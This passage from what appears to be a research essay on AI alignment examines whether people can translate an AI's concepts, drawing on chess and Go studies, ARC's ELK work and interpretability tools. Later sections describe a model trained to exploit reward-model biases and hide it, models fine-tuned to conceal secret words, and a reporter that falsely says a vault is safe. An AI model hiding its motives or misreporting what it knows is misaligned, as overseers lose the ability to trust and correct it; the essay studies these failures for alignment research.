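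To extract individual concepts, the researchers selected positions where two late versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each position they compared the continuation that AlphaZero considered best with one that it had examined and judged worse. They then looked for a direction in the network's activations, a vector v, that separated the two:

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every t ≤ T

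Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the activations after t moves of the better and the worse continuation, and T is the number of moves the researchers followed. The constraint requires the concept to be at least as present in the better continuation as in the worse one at every step. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, leaves most entries at zero, so the vector contains little beyond what is needed to tell the continuations apart. For plans that work by avoiding something, the researchers reversed the inequality.

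This produced many vectors, and two filters removed more than 98% of them. The first kept only concepts that could be taught to another AI. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of a concept's test positions. The researchers trained it on other positions that illustrated the concept, then checked whether it agreed with the final version more often on positions it had not seen. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors. The second kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it more accurately than directions from human games did. It removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors.

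Not all of the discarded vectors were unteachable. Schut and colleagues link the 97.6% figure to the requirement that the student start with little agreement, so many of the discarded vectors may have been ideas that earlier versions of AlphaZero already had. The researchers also expected some vectors to apply only to a single position. Even so, because of the filters, the human experiment could test only concepts that an AI had already learned from examples. It could not show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people can learn.

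Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first attempted puzzles based on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles, and then attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
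| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The player who started lowest gained most and the one who started highest gained least, as one would expect if luck had a large effect on individual scores.

The paper describes no control group of players. Among the AI students, those who studied random positions from AlphaZero's games improved less than those who studied a concept. Without a similar comparison for the grandmasters, it is hard to know how much of their improvement came from the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the examples may have only prompted the players to look for stranger moves, although they think players this experienced are less susceptible to that. They call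 the study a proof of concept, which seems right.

One of the puzzles shows what these concepts are like. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved it two squares further, to g5, which tempts Black to attack it with a pawn, and then brought it back to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the cover around Black's king. AlphaZero could then give up its queen for a knight and a bishop and come out ahead, whereas the same sacrifice without the pawn move would lose. Every step makes sense to a chess player. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing the queen are both old ideas, but their combination surprised the grandmaster, who called it useful but "not natural".

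The connection between this position and the others that illustrate the same concept is much less clear. Schut and colleagues admit that it may not be obvious to humans, and their method doesn't describe the concept in words. The grandmaster who studied the concept still improved from none out of four to two out of four.

So the player may have learned the concept without anyone being able to say what it is. The deferral argument requires translating the AI's concepts into ones that people already have, whereas Schut and colleagues tried to teach people a new concept. That could help overseers who are among the best in their field and have time to study, but it would not let them ask a system an ordinary question and get a true answer.

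### Putting an engine's reasons into words

Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, asked language models to explain in familiar terms why Stockfish 18 rates one move above another, a task closer to translation. Stockfish is far stronger than any human. The models included Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

Explanations are easy to make up and hard to grade, so Press and Golubev required each one to contain *motifs*, features that a short computer program can detect on the board. For each of 100 starting positions, they gave a model four positions that followed from the better move and four that followed from a worse one. A good motif should be present in the first four and absent from the other four. They then tested each motif on 24 new positions. In eight of these, the player had started with the better move but later lost the advantage.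 These eight catch motifs that detect an irrelevant detail, such as a Black pawn on d6. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy on any of the three groups.

The models did badly when simply asked for motifs. Fable 5 averaged 3.1%, and the best of the eight models averaged 17.3%. Press and Golubev then had each model build a collection of motifs over 100 rounds, keeping those that occurred more often in winning than in losing positions. Fable 5 reached 29.6% using its own collection, the highest score of any model. A similar procedure raised its score in Go from 15.9% to 31.4%.

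These low scores don't show that Stockfish uses concepts people lack. It evaluates millions of positions a second, and an advantage that depends on exact calculation may have no short explanation in any vocabulary. Schut and colleagues make a related distinction between strength that comes from computing power and strength that comes from new knowledge or new ways of reasoning. A system can greatly outperform people through calculation alone while using concepts they would recognise.

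Another result suggests that choosing the right motif for each position was a large part of the difficulty, and that the vocabulary was not the main limit. If someone who knew the answers had picked the best motif for each position from those that all eight models had selected, the score would have been 66%. Most of the collections included standard ideas, such as being ahead in material or having two bishops against one, but there were also stranger ones, such as a rule that counts only the pieces in a block of squares in the middle of the board.

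Fifteen titled players compared explanations from the two methods. They preferred the ones based on collected motifs in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so they may have had no real preference. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63% of the time.

Press and Golubev say that their score measures how well a motif separates good positions from bad ones, not whether it reproduces the engine's reasoning. A high-scoring explanation could therefore give a good human reason for a move that Stockfish chose in some other way. This does little harm in chess, since the move is equally good either way. It would matter in the SmartVault, because whether an explanation matches the AI's reasoning is what distinguishes a direct translator from a human simulator.

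### People catching up in Go

Go provides the clearest example of a system that first converged on human ideas and then departed from them. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), DeepMind's David Silver recalls the 40 days in which AlphaGo Zero taught itself the game. It rediscovered the *joseki*, standard corner sequences that people had refined over thousands of years. It later replaced some of them with its own sequences, which professionals have since studied and adopted.

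Silver's account is a recollection rather than a measurement, but it fits premise 1 well. It also suggests that divergence above human level can be mild. The new sequences were still joseki, and people could learn them after seeing them. The same is largely true of Move 37, the most famous move in AlphaGo's 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. The move astonished Go players, and some thought the operator had made a mistake. Yet Silver can describe it in ordinary Go terms as a "shoulder hit" on the fifth line, though players learn to use shoulder hits only on the third or fourth. People already had a word for the move, and AlphaGo's evaluation differed from theirs on when it was good.

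Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, tried to measure how far professionals' play has moved towards that of the engines. They treated the groups of stones and contested areas on the board as a network, with stronger links between those whose fates depended on each other. From this network they calculated a number called strategic tension, which is high when one move can affect many parts of the board.

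In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was roughly constant until 2007, rose from about 2008, peaked in 2016–2019 and then settled above its earlier level. Professionals are now close to strong engines on this measure. Better play alone probably doesn't explain the change, because among amateurs, stronger players have lower tension. But the rise began eight years before AlphaGo's victory. The researchers link its start to earlier Go programs, but a correlation over time can't establish that, and some other change in the professional game might have contributed.

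A small gap between professionals and engines remains. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that human players settle vulnerable groups early to keep the position simple enough for their working memory. If so, part of what people mean by a good position is that they can manage it, which depends on the player as well as the board. This would be a modest example of the reflective concepts that Yudkowsky expected to diverge most. There would be no reason for a machine with a different kind of memory to count the same positions as manageable.

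### From games to science

All of this evidence comes from settings with a fixed and agreed ontology. A chess program and its opponent both describe a position by saying which piece is on which square, and no discovery could change what the pieces are. Checkmate means the same thing to both of them however strong the program becomes. The diamond maximizer failed because a better theory did not include the objects in its goal, which cannot happen in chess. Chess players can also see the whole board, whereas a theft in the SmartVault could be hidden. Games can therefore show whether two learners form similar intermediate ideas about objects that both were given, but not whether they would agree on the objects.

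In science, a learner may have to decide what the objects are. Dharna and colleagues mention algorithms that proposed quantum optics experiments that researchers at first dismissed as impossible and later validated. Like Move 37, these proposals surprised people, who could still understand and test them. People can carry out such an experiment and may still learn little about the concepts, if any, behind its design.

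Models trained on protein sequences, genomes or medical scans would provide a harder test, because nobody has a complete list of biological concepts to compare them with. A feature that corresponded to a known binding site would support convergence, as piece values did in AlphaZero. A feature that matched nothing known could be real biology that nobody has described, a side effect of how laboratories collected the data, or a useful regularity with no compact description in human terms. Chess researchers could test whether an unfamiliar concept was useful by teaching it to a student and having the student choose moves. The equivalent in biology is often a laboratory experiment, and a successful one would show that the feature was useful before anyone knew what it meant.

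The number of features that match known biology would therefore be a poor measure of how alien a model is. A high number would show that the model had learned much of what biologists know. The deferral argument depends on the features that don't match, and on whether people could learn the concepts behind them, as the grandmasters perhaps did.

Premise 1 also assumes that "human level" is a single point that a system passes once. AlphaZero is far above human level at chess but can do almost nothing else. The network that Lomasov and colleagues studied plays standard chess at grandmaster level but a close variant at near amateur level. A general system is likely to pass people in some fields long before others. Its concepts might then diverge from ours in biology, or in predicting what people will do, while it is still worse than a good researcher at working out how to translate them. An assistant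 with the same uneven abilities would be little help at that point, even if its average performance across all tasks were close to human. To support the deferral argument, premise 1 would have to hold in each field where a mistranslation could do serious harm, which excludes chess and Go.

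## Whether honest assistants could keep up with what a model learns

Premise 2 of the deferral argument is that alignment assistants will do translation research at least as well as people. Even if they do, and are completely honest, they may be unable to explain everything another AI has learned. ARC's researchers examined this possibility in 2021, when they asked how assistants could help with the SmartVault.

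ARC's researchers played a game with two roles. A *builder* proposes a way to train a reporter. A *breaker* then describes a possible world in which this training produces a bad reporter, meaning one that gives a plainly false answer even though the predictor has learned the true one. The builder can argue that the world makes no sense or propose a new way to train the reporter. The breaker only has to show that the world is possible, not that it is likely. The researchers chose this standard because they feared that a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, with little time left to replace it.

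A counterexample in this game therefore shows that a strategy isn't guaranteed to work. Most people who would leave translation to assistants want a good chance of success and don't expect a guarantee, so the likelihood of each counterexample also matters to them.

### When explaining costs more than learning

The builder first tries to get better labels from people alone. One person operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and then labels what really happened. Suppose a person could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator exploits one, while the observers happen to check a few others and conclude that all is well. A reporter that imitates the observers gets this case wrong.

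But training might produce a reporter that checks for all hundred flaws and reasons as well as it can in human concepts. It would score as well as a direct translator but still miss an attack that corrupts the camera's memory through a property of transistors that no human understands.

So the builder brings in AI assistants to extend human understanding. The assistants propose hypotheses, run experiments and explain the results until people also know about the transistors and can stage and label attacks of that kind. ARC's researchers assumed for the sake of argument that methods such as debate had made the assistants honest. Christiano thought the most severe difficulties were those that would remain even with honest assistants.

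The breaker answers that an assistant able to teach people everything the SmartVault AI knows might take far more computation to train than the SmartVault AI itself. This could happen where gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, needs much less effort than science to acquire the same knowledge. Gradient descent makes a long series of small adjustments to the network's parameters to improve its predictions, and no adjustment has to make sense to anyone. Science has to change the human picture of the world in ways that people understand. ARC's researchers saw no reason why the two processes should need the same effort.

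They compared this to protein folding. DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein will take. A model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does could easily cost much more to train than a more powerful successor to AlphaFold. Biologists might then come to rely on networks they understood nothing about except that the predictions were good.

In the vault, the reporter would base its answers on the best human-understandable picture of the world that the assistants could build with the resources they had. The assistants would check those answers on the training cases and find no mistakes, because they would lack the same knowledge as people. If the SmartVault AI later exploited something outside that picture, the reporter would still report that the diamond was safe.

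This is a thought experiment about the relative resources required, which nobody has measured. ARC's researchers left open whether the builder could show that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can.

### Adopting the best model directly

If gradient descent is so efficient, people could use it to choose their own picture of the world. Christiano's proposal for doing this is called *imitative generalization*. Suppose, for example, that every husky in a labelled collection of dog photos stands on snow, but some huskies in a new, unlabelled collection stand on grass. A network trained on the first collection may learn that white pixels in the lower half of a photo mean "husky". Even a person who had never seen a husky would find that rule absurd. Imitative generalization uses this human judgement in three steps.

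1. People judge how plausible different sets of instructions, z, are as descriptions of dog breeds. They also judge how likely a label y would be for a photograph x if z were correct. Models learn to imitate both kinds of judgement, since people could not make enough of them.
2. A search finds the instructions z* that maximise log P(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z). P(z) is the plausibility of the instructions, and the sum runs over all the labelled photographs.
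3. People use z* to label photographs from the new collection, and another model learns to imitate those labels.

The rule about white pixels does well on the sum but badly on P(z), so "a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" scores higher overall. Asking a network to explain its own predictions would not work as well, because the explanation might sound sensible but have nothing to do with how the network predicts. Here people use z to make the predictions themselves.

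For the SmartVault, z would be a change to people's whole picture of the world, and the search would look for the change that best lets them predict the camera footage. Written instructions would probably be far too long, so z could instead be a neural network with notes on what each part detects. But the search could then attach the note "husky" to the part that detects snow without making the predictions on the training photographs any worse. To catch the mistake, people would have to notice that ears, tail and coat have no effect on the supposed husky detector. The proposed solution therefore includes ontology identification as one of its own steps.

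The builder hopes that the new picture will add facts about transistors and leave "diamond" and "robber" as they were. In the breaker's counterexample, the picture that predicts best may contain neither concept, or it may keep the words but change what they stand for, which is worse if nobody notices. People who adopted such a picture could predict the footage very well and still be unable to say whether anyone had stolen the diamond. Honest assistants could not tell them, because they would have no translation either.

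P(z) gives some protection, since people would presumably find a world without solid objects implausible. But the search may lose predictive power as it gives more weight to familiarity.

### Studying a finished model

ARC's researchers had the builder reply that even if people could never have discovered the best picture through science, they can study it once they have it. Suppose that aliens who simulate our universe gave us their program, a computer to run it on, and the software that turns its states into video. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the program's rules from scratch, but once they had the program, they might match its parts to familiar objects in a few years. The right match might be obvious once someone found it.

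Recent research on protein folding gives this reply some support. *Two Stages of Folding* (2026) describes the same two stages of computation in three folding models, ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1. Early layers pass biochemical information, such as electric charge, from the protein's sequence into a representation of pairs of positions. Later layers represent the distances between those positions. By altering either kind of information inside the network, the researchers could make it fold a stretch of protein into a hairpin. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) breaks ESMFold's folding module down into features, uses a language model to label each one, and traces how some features affect others.

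Both teams learned this by looking inside finished models, without first having to work out their own theory of folding. But their explanations are partial and concern how a network computes a protein's shape, whereas ARC's comparison was with a model that explains why the protein takes that shape.

ARC has found complete explanations much harder. Its *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, contains networks that perform simple tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. The largest that the researchers more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. They also put substantial effort into one with 432, which finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. They worked out roughly what five of its 16 neurons compute. Several of these keep track of the largest number so far while ignoring one position. Using this idea, the researchers built a network by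 hand that is right 99% of the time, but they couldn't match most of the trained network's neurons to their own, so they still didn't know how the trained network does the task. In August, Hilton's *Miniature mathematical mysteries* (2026) still described networks of this size as remarkably challenging to interpret fully.

ARC's standard is strict, however. An explanation must make it possible to estimate the network's accuracy from its structure alone, at least as well as testing the network on random inputs would with the same amount of computation. Someone who only wants to find the concept "diamond" inside a network may need to understand much less.

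The reply about finished models did not satisfy ARC's researchers even in theory. They wanted to describe how people would recognise the correct match in any model, not just hope that they would. They didn't expect anyone to have time to carry out the procedure, but they wanted to be convinced that a team with enough time could. Without such a procedure, people and their assistants would have a model that predicts well but no rule for telling a direct translator from a human simulator. A match that seems obvious could also be wrong, because a reporter can easily invent the structure people hope to find when the translation is more complicated than the model.

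In early 2022, ARC offered prizes for proposals that might supply such a rule. ARC's *ELK prize results* reports 197 entries and 32 prizes, along with counterexamples to all the main types of proposal. One idea was to penalise a reporter whose answers jump when the world changes only slightly. Suppose a thief puts a false picture in front of the camera, a little faster on each attempt. Once the switch fits between two frames, a human simulator abruptly changes its answer from "stolen" to "safe", while a direct translator still answers "stolen". However, it is hard to tell from the predictor's internal state how much the world has changed. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, adding the word "not" barely alters its internal state but greatly changes the world it describes.

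### The limit on cost

All of this assumes that a solution has to be *competitive*. ARC's researchers required that training with the solution take only slightly more computation than training the same model without it, and that the resulting system run about as fast and perform about as well. They feared that developers would otherwise have an economic reason to choose the dangerous version.

If we drop this condition, doing science with assistants becomes possible again. People could spend a thousand times as much on explaining a model as on training it, and could keep "diamond" in their picture of the world at every step. The missing-concept problem need not arise, because the builder turned to imitative generalization only to save computation. But the deferral argument would then depend much more on premise 5, because developers would have to wait and pay for the explanation. They might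 accept a fixed multiple of the training cost, especially if governments required it. If the cost of explaining grew faster than the cost of training, people would fall further behind with each new model.

Since 2022, ARC has hoped that finding explanations won't take too much computation. *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* suggests searching for an explanation while the model trains. If the explanation had no more parameters than the model, a simple search for it should take no longer than training. Some explanations need more, though. For example, the rules of the Game of Life are very short, but explaining a regularity in it may require describing a complicated pattern of cells, such as a glider, which travels across the grid. However, gliders can cause a noticeable regularity only if they often arise by chance, so a search that uses as much computation as the simulation should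 find them too.

*Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) calls it a bold bet to hope that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of interesting phenomena by hand, which gives Christiano some reason for optimism, but he still puts the odds below 50%. ARC has had one early success, with networks that have not learned anything yet. Its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* presents a method that estimates the average output of large random networks without running them, and does so more accurately than sampling.

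Even if this bet succeeded, people might still not understand the model. ARC considers it much harder to find an explanation that humans can follow than to find any explanation at all. In *Competing with sampling*, the explanation may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself, and an algorithm uses it rather than a person. Such an explanation might be enough to detect that a camera shows a diamond for an unusual reason, but it would not help assistants teach people what the model knows.

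Limiting ourselves to narrow elicitation, where every question has a clear answer, helps less than one might expect, because people may still need to know just as much to check the simpler answers. Anyone could understand the answer "the diamond is gone" without learning about transistors, but under the builder's plan, someone has to label cases like this during training, and they need to know how the attack works to do that.

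A better defence of the deferral argument is that the assistants would have a different task. ARC's builder uses them to teach people what one particular model knows. An alignment assistant could instead invent a training method that reliably produces direct translators, and that method might work for every later model. This remains possible however much work it takes to explain any one model's knowledge. But the assistants would have to solve the problem ARC was working on, and honesty doesn't guarantee that they can.

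### Automating science or automating interpretability

One reader who approached ARC's report as a logician argued that ELK amounts to automating either science or interpretability. Training a reporter on human answers means searching for an interpretation of the predictor's network that makes those answers true. Many interpretations can do this, perhaps including some that match "diamond" to the network's representation of eggs. The larger the network is relative to the set of answers, the more such interpretations there are likely to be.

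Improving the answers until they record what really happened in the vault, even in cases that would fool anyone, would mean automating science. The reader thought this would take a lot of resources and still not show what the predictor believes. If the predictor is mistaken about the vault, a reporter trained on the truth will give the correct answer and hide the mistake.

The reader preferred to train the reporter on the work of interpretability experts, who would identify what each part of the network represents. They would start early in training, while the network was still simple enough to understand, and follow each concept from its first appearance. The reader acknowledged that interpretability was far from ready for this, and that the reporter would copy any systematic mistakes the experts made.

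These may not be the only options, since a reporter trained in the ordinary way might happen to generalise correctly. But the argument suggests that assistants would be most useful for interpretability, which starts from a finished model and divides into many small tasks, some of which people can check by experiment. Using science to try to match everything the model knows has neither advantage.

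In practice, it may be hard to explain what a model has learned without also discovering things it hasn't. A former ARC researcher gave the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity explains both. A search that rewards better explanations might rediscover Newton's theory, which the model never learned, and run out of computation before it found any sign of deception. Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC now plans to take simple facts about the data as given and explain only what the network computes from them. ARC can't properly test this plan until it can explain networks that do purely computational tasks.

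Even a faithful interpretation can leave out what matters most. Suppose it is 1763, a century before anyone discovered that "jade" refers to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A vault holds a piece of jadeite, and an AI plans to turn it into nephrite. The owners would care about the change if they knew the difference. If they ask whether the jade will still be in the vault, an honest assistant will answer yes. A better one would add that the answer leaves out something they have no concept for. But the more the AI learned, the more often the assistant's answers would carry this warning, and the owners would have to choose between trusting the AI blindly and allowing only plans they understood.

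## Automated interpretability as a trial of concept mapping

To warn the jade's owners, an assistant would have to find the unfamiliar concept inside the other AI and then put it into words. Language models already attempt both steps in *automated interpretability*, the use of AI systems to explain what the internal parts of a neural network represent. This is the closest existing test of the work that the deferral argument would leave to alignment assistants. It is an easy test, because most of the networks studied learned from human text and the explainer is usually at least as capable as the network it explains.

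### Predicting activity from a description

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. At each token, every *neuron* in the model outputs one number, its *activation*. To explain a neuron, researchers record its activations over a large amount of text and show an explainer model the passages where they are highest. The explainer writes a short description of what these passages have in common. Another model then reads the description, but not the activations, and predicts where the neuron will be active in new text. The better its predictions match the real activations, the higher the description scores.

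Suppose a neuron is active only on text about places in Colorado, but the explainer writes that it responds to places in the United States. Researchers test this description on ten passages where the neuron is active and ten random ones, one of which mentions Chicago. The predicting model marks all ten Colorado passages and the Chicago one as active, so it gets 19 of the 20 right. If the researchers replace the random passages with ten about other American states, it gets only ten right.

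| Description | Tested against random text | Tested against text about other states |
|---|---|---|
| Places in the United States | 19 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Places in Colorado | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

A description can also be wrong without being too broad. In the SmartVault, a neuron might be active whenever the camera shows a diamond, and the explainer might write "the diamond is in the vault". On ordinary footage, the camera shows the diamond exactly when it is in the vault, so the description scores perfectly, and only footage of a concealed theft would expose the mistake.

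Predicting when a neuron is active also doesn't explain what it does. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the open model Llama-3.1-8B that pushes the model towards writing "John" in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron is active does not mention John.

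The method gave poor results at first. Cammarata started the 2023 OpenAI project that used language models to explain neurons, and describes it in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable. Either the language models were bad at explaining neurons or most neurons had no short explanation, and much of the field concluded the latter. Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many respond to mixtures of apparently unrelated inputs. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers therefore turned to *sparse autoencoders*, extra networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few *features* from a long learned list, hoping that each feature would have a single meaning.

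Plausible explanations are weak evidence. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that sparse autoencoders and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.) This may be because some of the patterns in text survive passing through a random network. A good score therefore means little unless the same method does much worse on an untrained network.

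### Asking a model about another model's activations

A more recent approach trains a language model, called an *activation oracle*, to answer questions about another model's activations, which it takes as input alongside ordinary text. This approach does not need separate descriptions of neurons, and it is the closest thing yet to the reporter ARC imagined.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made each oracle from a copy of the model it would read. They trained it on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples were questions about instructions the model had received, and others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review was positive. In the rest, the oracle had to predict the text before or after the point where the researchers took the activations.

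To test the oracles, the team needed known facts that a model would not readily reveal about itself. Researchers can create such facts by *fine-tuning*, which means training a finished model further, to give it a property they choose. In one test, 20 versions of the open model Gemma 2 each gave clues to a secret word without stating it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. In another, a model followed coded instructions without revealing them, and the corresponding scores were 59% and 52%. On two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracle also did at least as well as the best method that didn't look inside the model, which had the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is".

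An oracle might appear to interpret activations when it only reconstructs the text that produced them. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food, and then gave the models only a name. Oracles for the open models recovered about 14% of the facts, compared with about 5% without any oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered 35%. The open models themselves answered more than 80% of such questions correctly when asked directly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. The activations may therefore not have contained the facts in a form that any reader of them could easily use.

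These are real successes, since the oracles had never seen activations from a fine-tuned model. But an oracle that misses four out of five secret words is not yet a reliable reporter. Its training did not teach it to admit uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues found that it often guesses when it has little information. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites tests on safety tasks in which about half of the oracles' free-text answers were too generic to check.

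It would be natural to expect an oracle to improve if it trained on the very model it had to read. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words and trained an oracle on each copy. The effect was clearest in copies that had trained on nothing but giving clues:

| Model the oracle trained on | Hidden word recovered exactly |
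|---|---|
| The original model, which hides nothing | 94% |
| A copy hiding a different word | 71% |
| A copy hiding the same word | 35% |

A probe could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to report it, so the information had reached them. The differences were much smaller for copies that had learned to refuse questions about the word. Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that people have to test what an oracle has learned to report as well as what the activations contain, not that oracles are useless.

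This may happen because a concept present in every training example does not help the oracle tell one right answer from another, so the oracle learns to ignore it. If so, the finding matters for ontology identification, because the alien concepts people would most want to know about might be present in all of an AI's thinking, and training an oracle on that AI might teach it to leave them out.

### Turning a description back into an activation

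Activation oracles need training questions that people can already answer. In *natural language autoencoders*, a method from Anthropic, the training score comes from the activations instead. One model, the *verbalizer*, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. Another, the *reconstructor*, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measured success as the fraction of variance explained:

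FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the real activation, ĥ is the reconstruction, h̄ is the average activation, and E is the average over many examples. The FVE is 0 if the reconstructor always gives the average activation and 1 if it recovers every activation perfectly. The verbalizers' FVE started at about 0.3–0.4, after training on summaries of text written by Claude, and ended at 0.6–0.8.

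This design is attractive for mapping unfamiliar concepts because nobody has to know what an activation means to score a description of it. It has already helped with real problems. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker well before it wrote any Russian. Anthropic's researchers then looked for a cause and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

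The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to what the model did next. Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description of its activation mentioned a planned rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time, which is good evidence that the description had captured part of the plan.

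However, many of the descriptions' claims are false, even those about the text that the model has just read. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, from a summer 2026 research fellowship, reports that for Opus 4.6, claims about the theme of the text were true 64% of the time, claims about named people or things 28%, and claims about details 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes, and trusting a claim more when it recurs over several tokens. This advice is based on claims about the text, which people can check, and may not apply to claims about the model's thinking.

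*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tested how much the score depends on truth. The researchers trained two autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. One started from honest summaries by Claude, and the other from summaries in which they had asked Claude to make every statement false.

| Starting summaries | Final FVE | Claims true of the text at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.70 | 7.6% |
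| False | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The verbalizer trained on false descriptions scored almost as well as the one trained on honest descriptions, though almost none of its claims were true. The honestly trained verbalizer also became less truthful as its score improved, with its share of true claims falling from 21% to 7.6%. This may be partly because the score depends mostly on the last paragraph of each description, which quotes the final token, and Claude usually quoted that token correctly even when told to lie. An autoencoder trained only on these last paragraphs still scored 0.67.

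The experiment used one small model and little training data, so the exact figures may not hold for larger models. But Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6 fits the pattern, since it made far more true claims with a lower FVE of 0.61. The summaries that the verbalizer starts from seem to be largely what makes the descriptions readable and relevant. Claude wrote them in ordinary human concepts after seeing only the text, not the activations.

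### Agents that run the investigation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave these tools to an AI agent and asked it to investigate a model with a planted motive. An earlier team had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented research paper. The paper listed 52 biases supposedly shared by all *reward models*, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Some were harmless, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, but others were harmful, such as an aversion to advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to hide that it was doing so.

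The agent, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could talk to the suspect model and use a verbalizer on its activations. It succeeded if it found out that the model knew it was exploiting the biases of reward models. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed that it unexpectedly included chocolate, and read descriptions that connected the chocolate to "known reward model biases". Agents with the verbalizer could succeed without searching the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. They had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that explained the chocolate.

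This is a better test of concept mapping than guessing a secret word, because the agent had to find the idea that linked many odd habits. But its success depended on details such as the layer the verbalizer was trained on. A verbalizer trained on a later layer identified individual biases but not the idea behind them. The agent also had help that alignment assistants might lack, because the verbalizer began as a copy of the suspect model and so had also learned about the invented paper. Karvonen and colleagues cite evidence that models explain their own computations better than a different model does. People who wanted a weaker, more trustworthy assistant to translate a stronger AI would have to give up this advantage.

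Agents can also take over the explainer's role in describing neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had research agents experiment on the neurons of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B before describing them. Using these descriptions, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, as the Colorado example shows. But the researchers also used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of ten billion tokens, which they probably couldn't have done if the descriptions were simply too broad.

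Another of their tests comes closer to measuring whether a description captures what the model uses. They switched a neuron off, which made the model's predictions worse, then replaced its activations with ones that the judge model simulated from the description alone. Where neurons were highly active, this undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could undo. The test rules out descriptions of activity that makes no difference to the model, but an incorrect description can still pass if it happens to match the neuron on ordinary text.

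Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons can help an auditor find behaviour planted in a model. They compared each neuron in the fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. This method requires a version of the model from before the change, which would not exist for a concept that developed gradually during ordinary training.

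### The case for new words

All of these systems answer in ordinary language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, think this is a mistake. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept. For example, a model's idea of a good answer differs slightly from a person's. They propose *neologisms*, new words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach machines.

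One of their reasons is confirmation bias. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked fairly well whether a text was positive or negative, which became known as the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would rather write sentimentₘ, with m for "machine", as a reminder that what the neuron tracks probably differs from human ideas of sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. Automated explainers raise the same worry, because an explainer that can answer only in existing words will report existing concepts whatever it is explaining.

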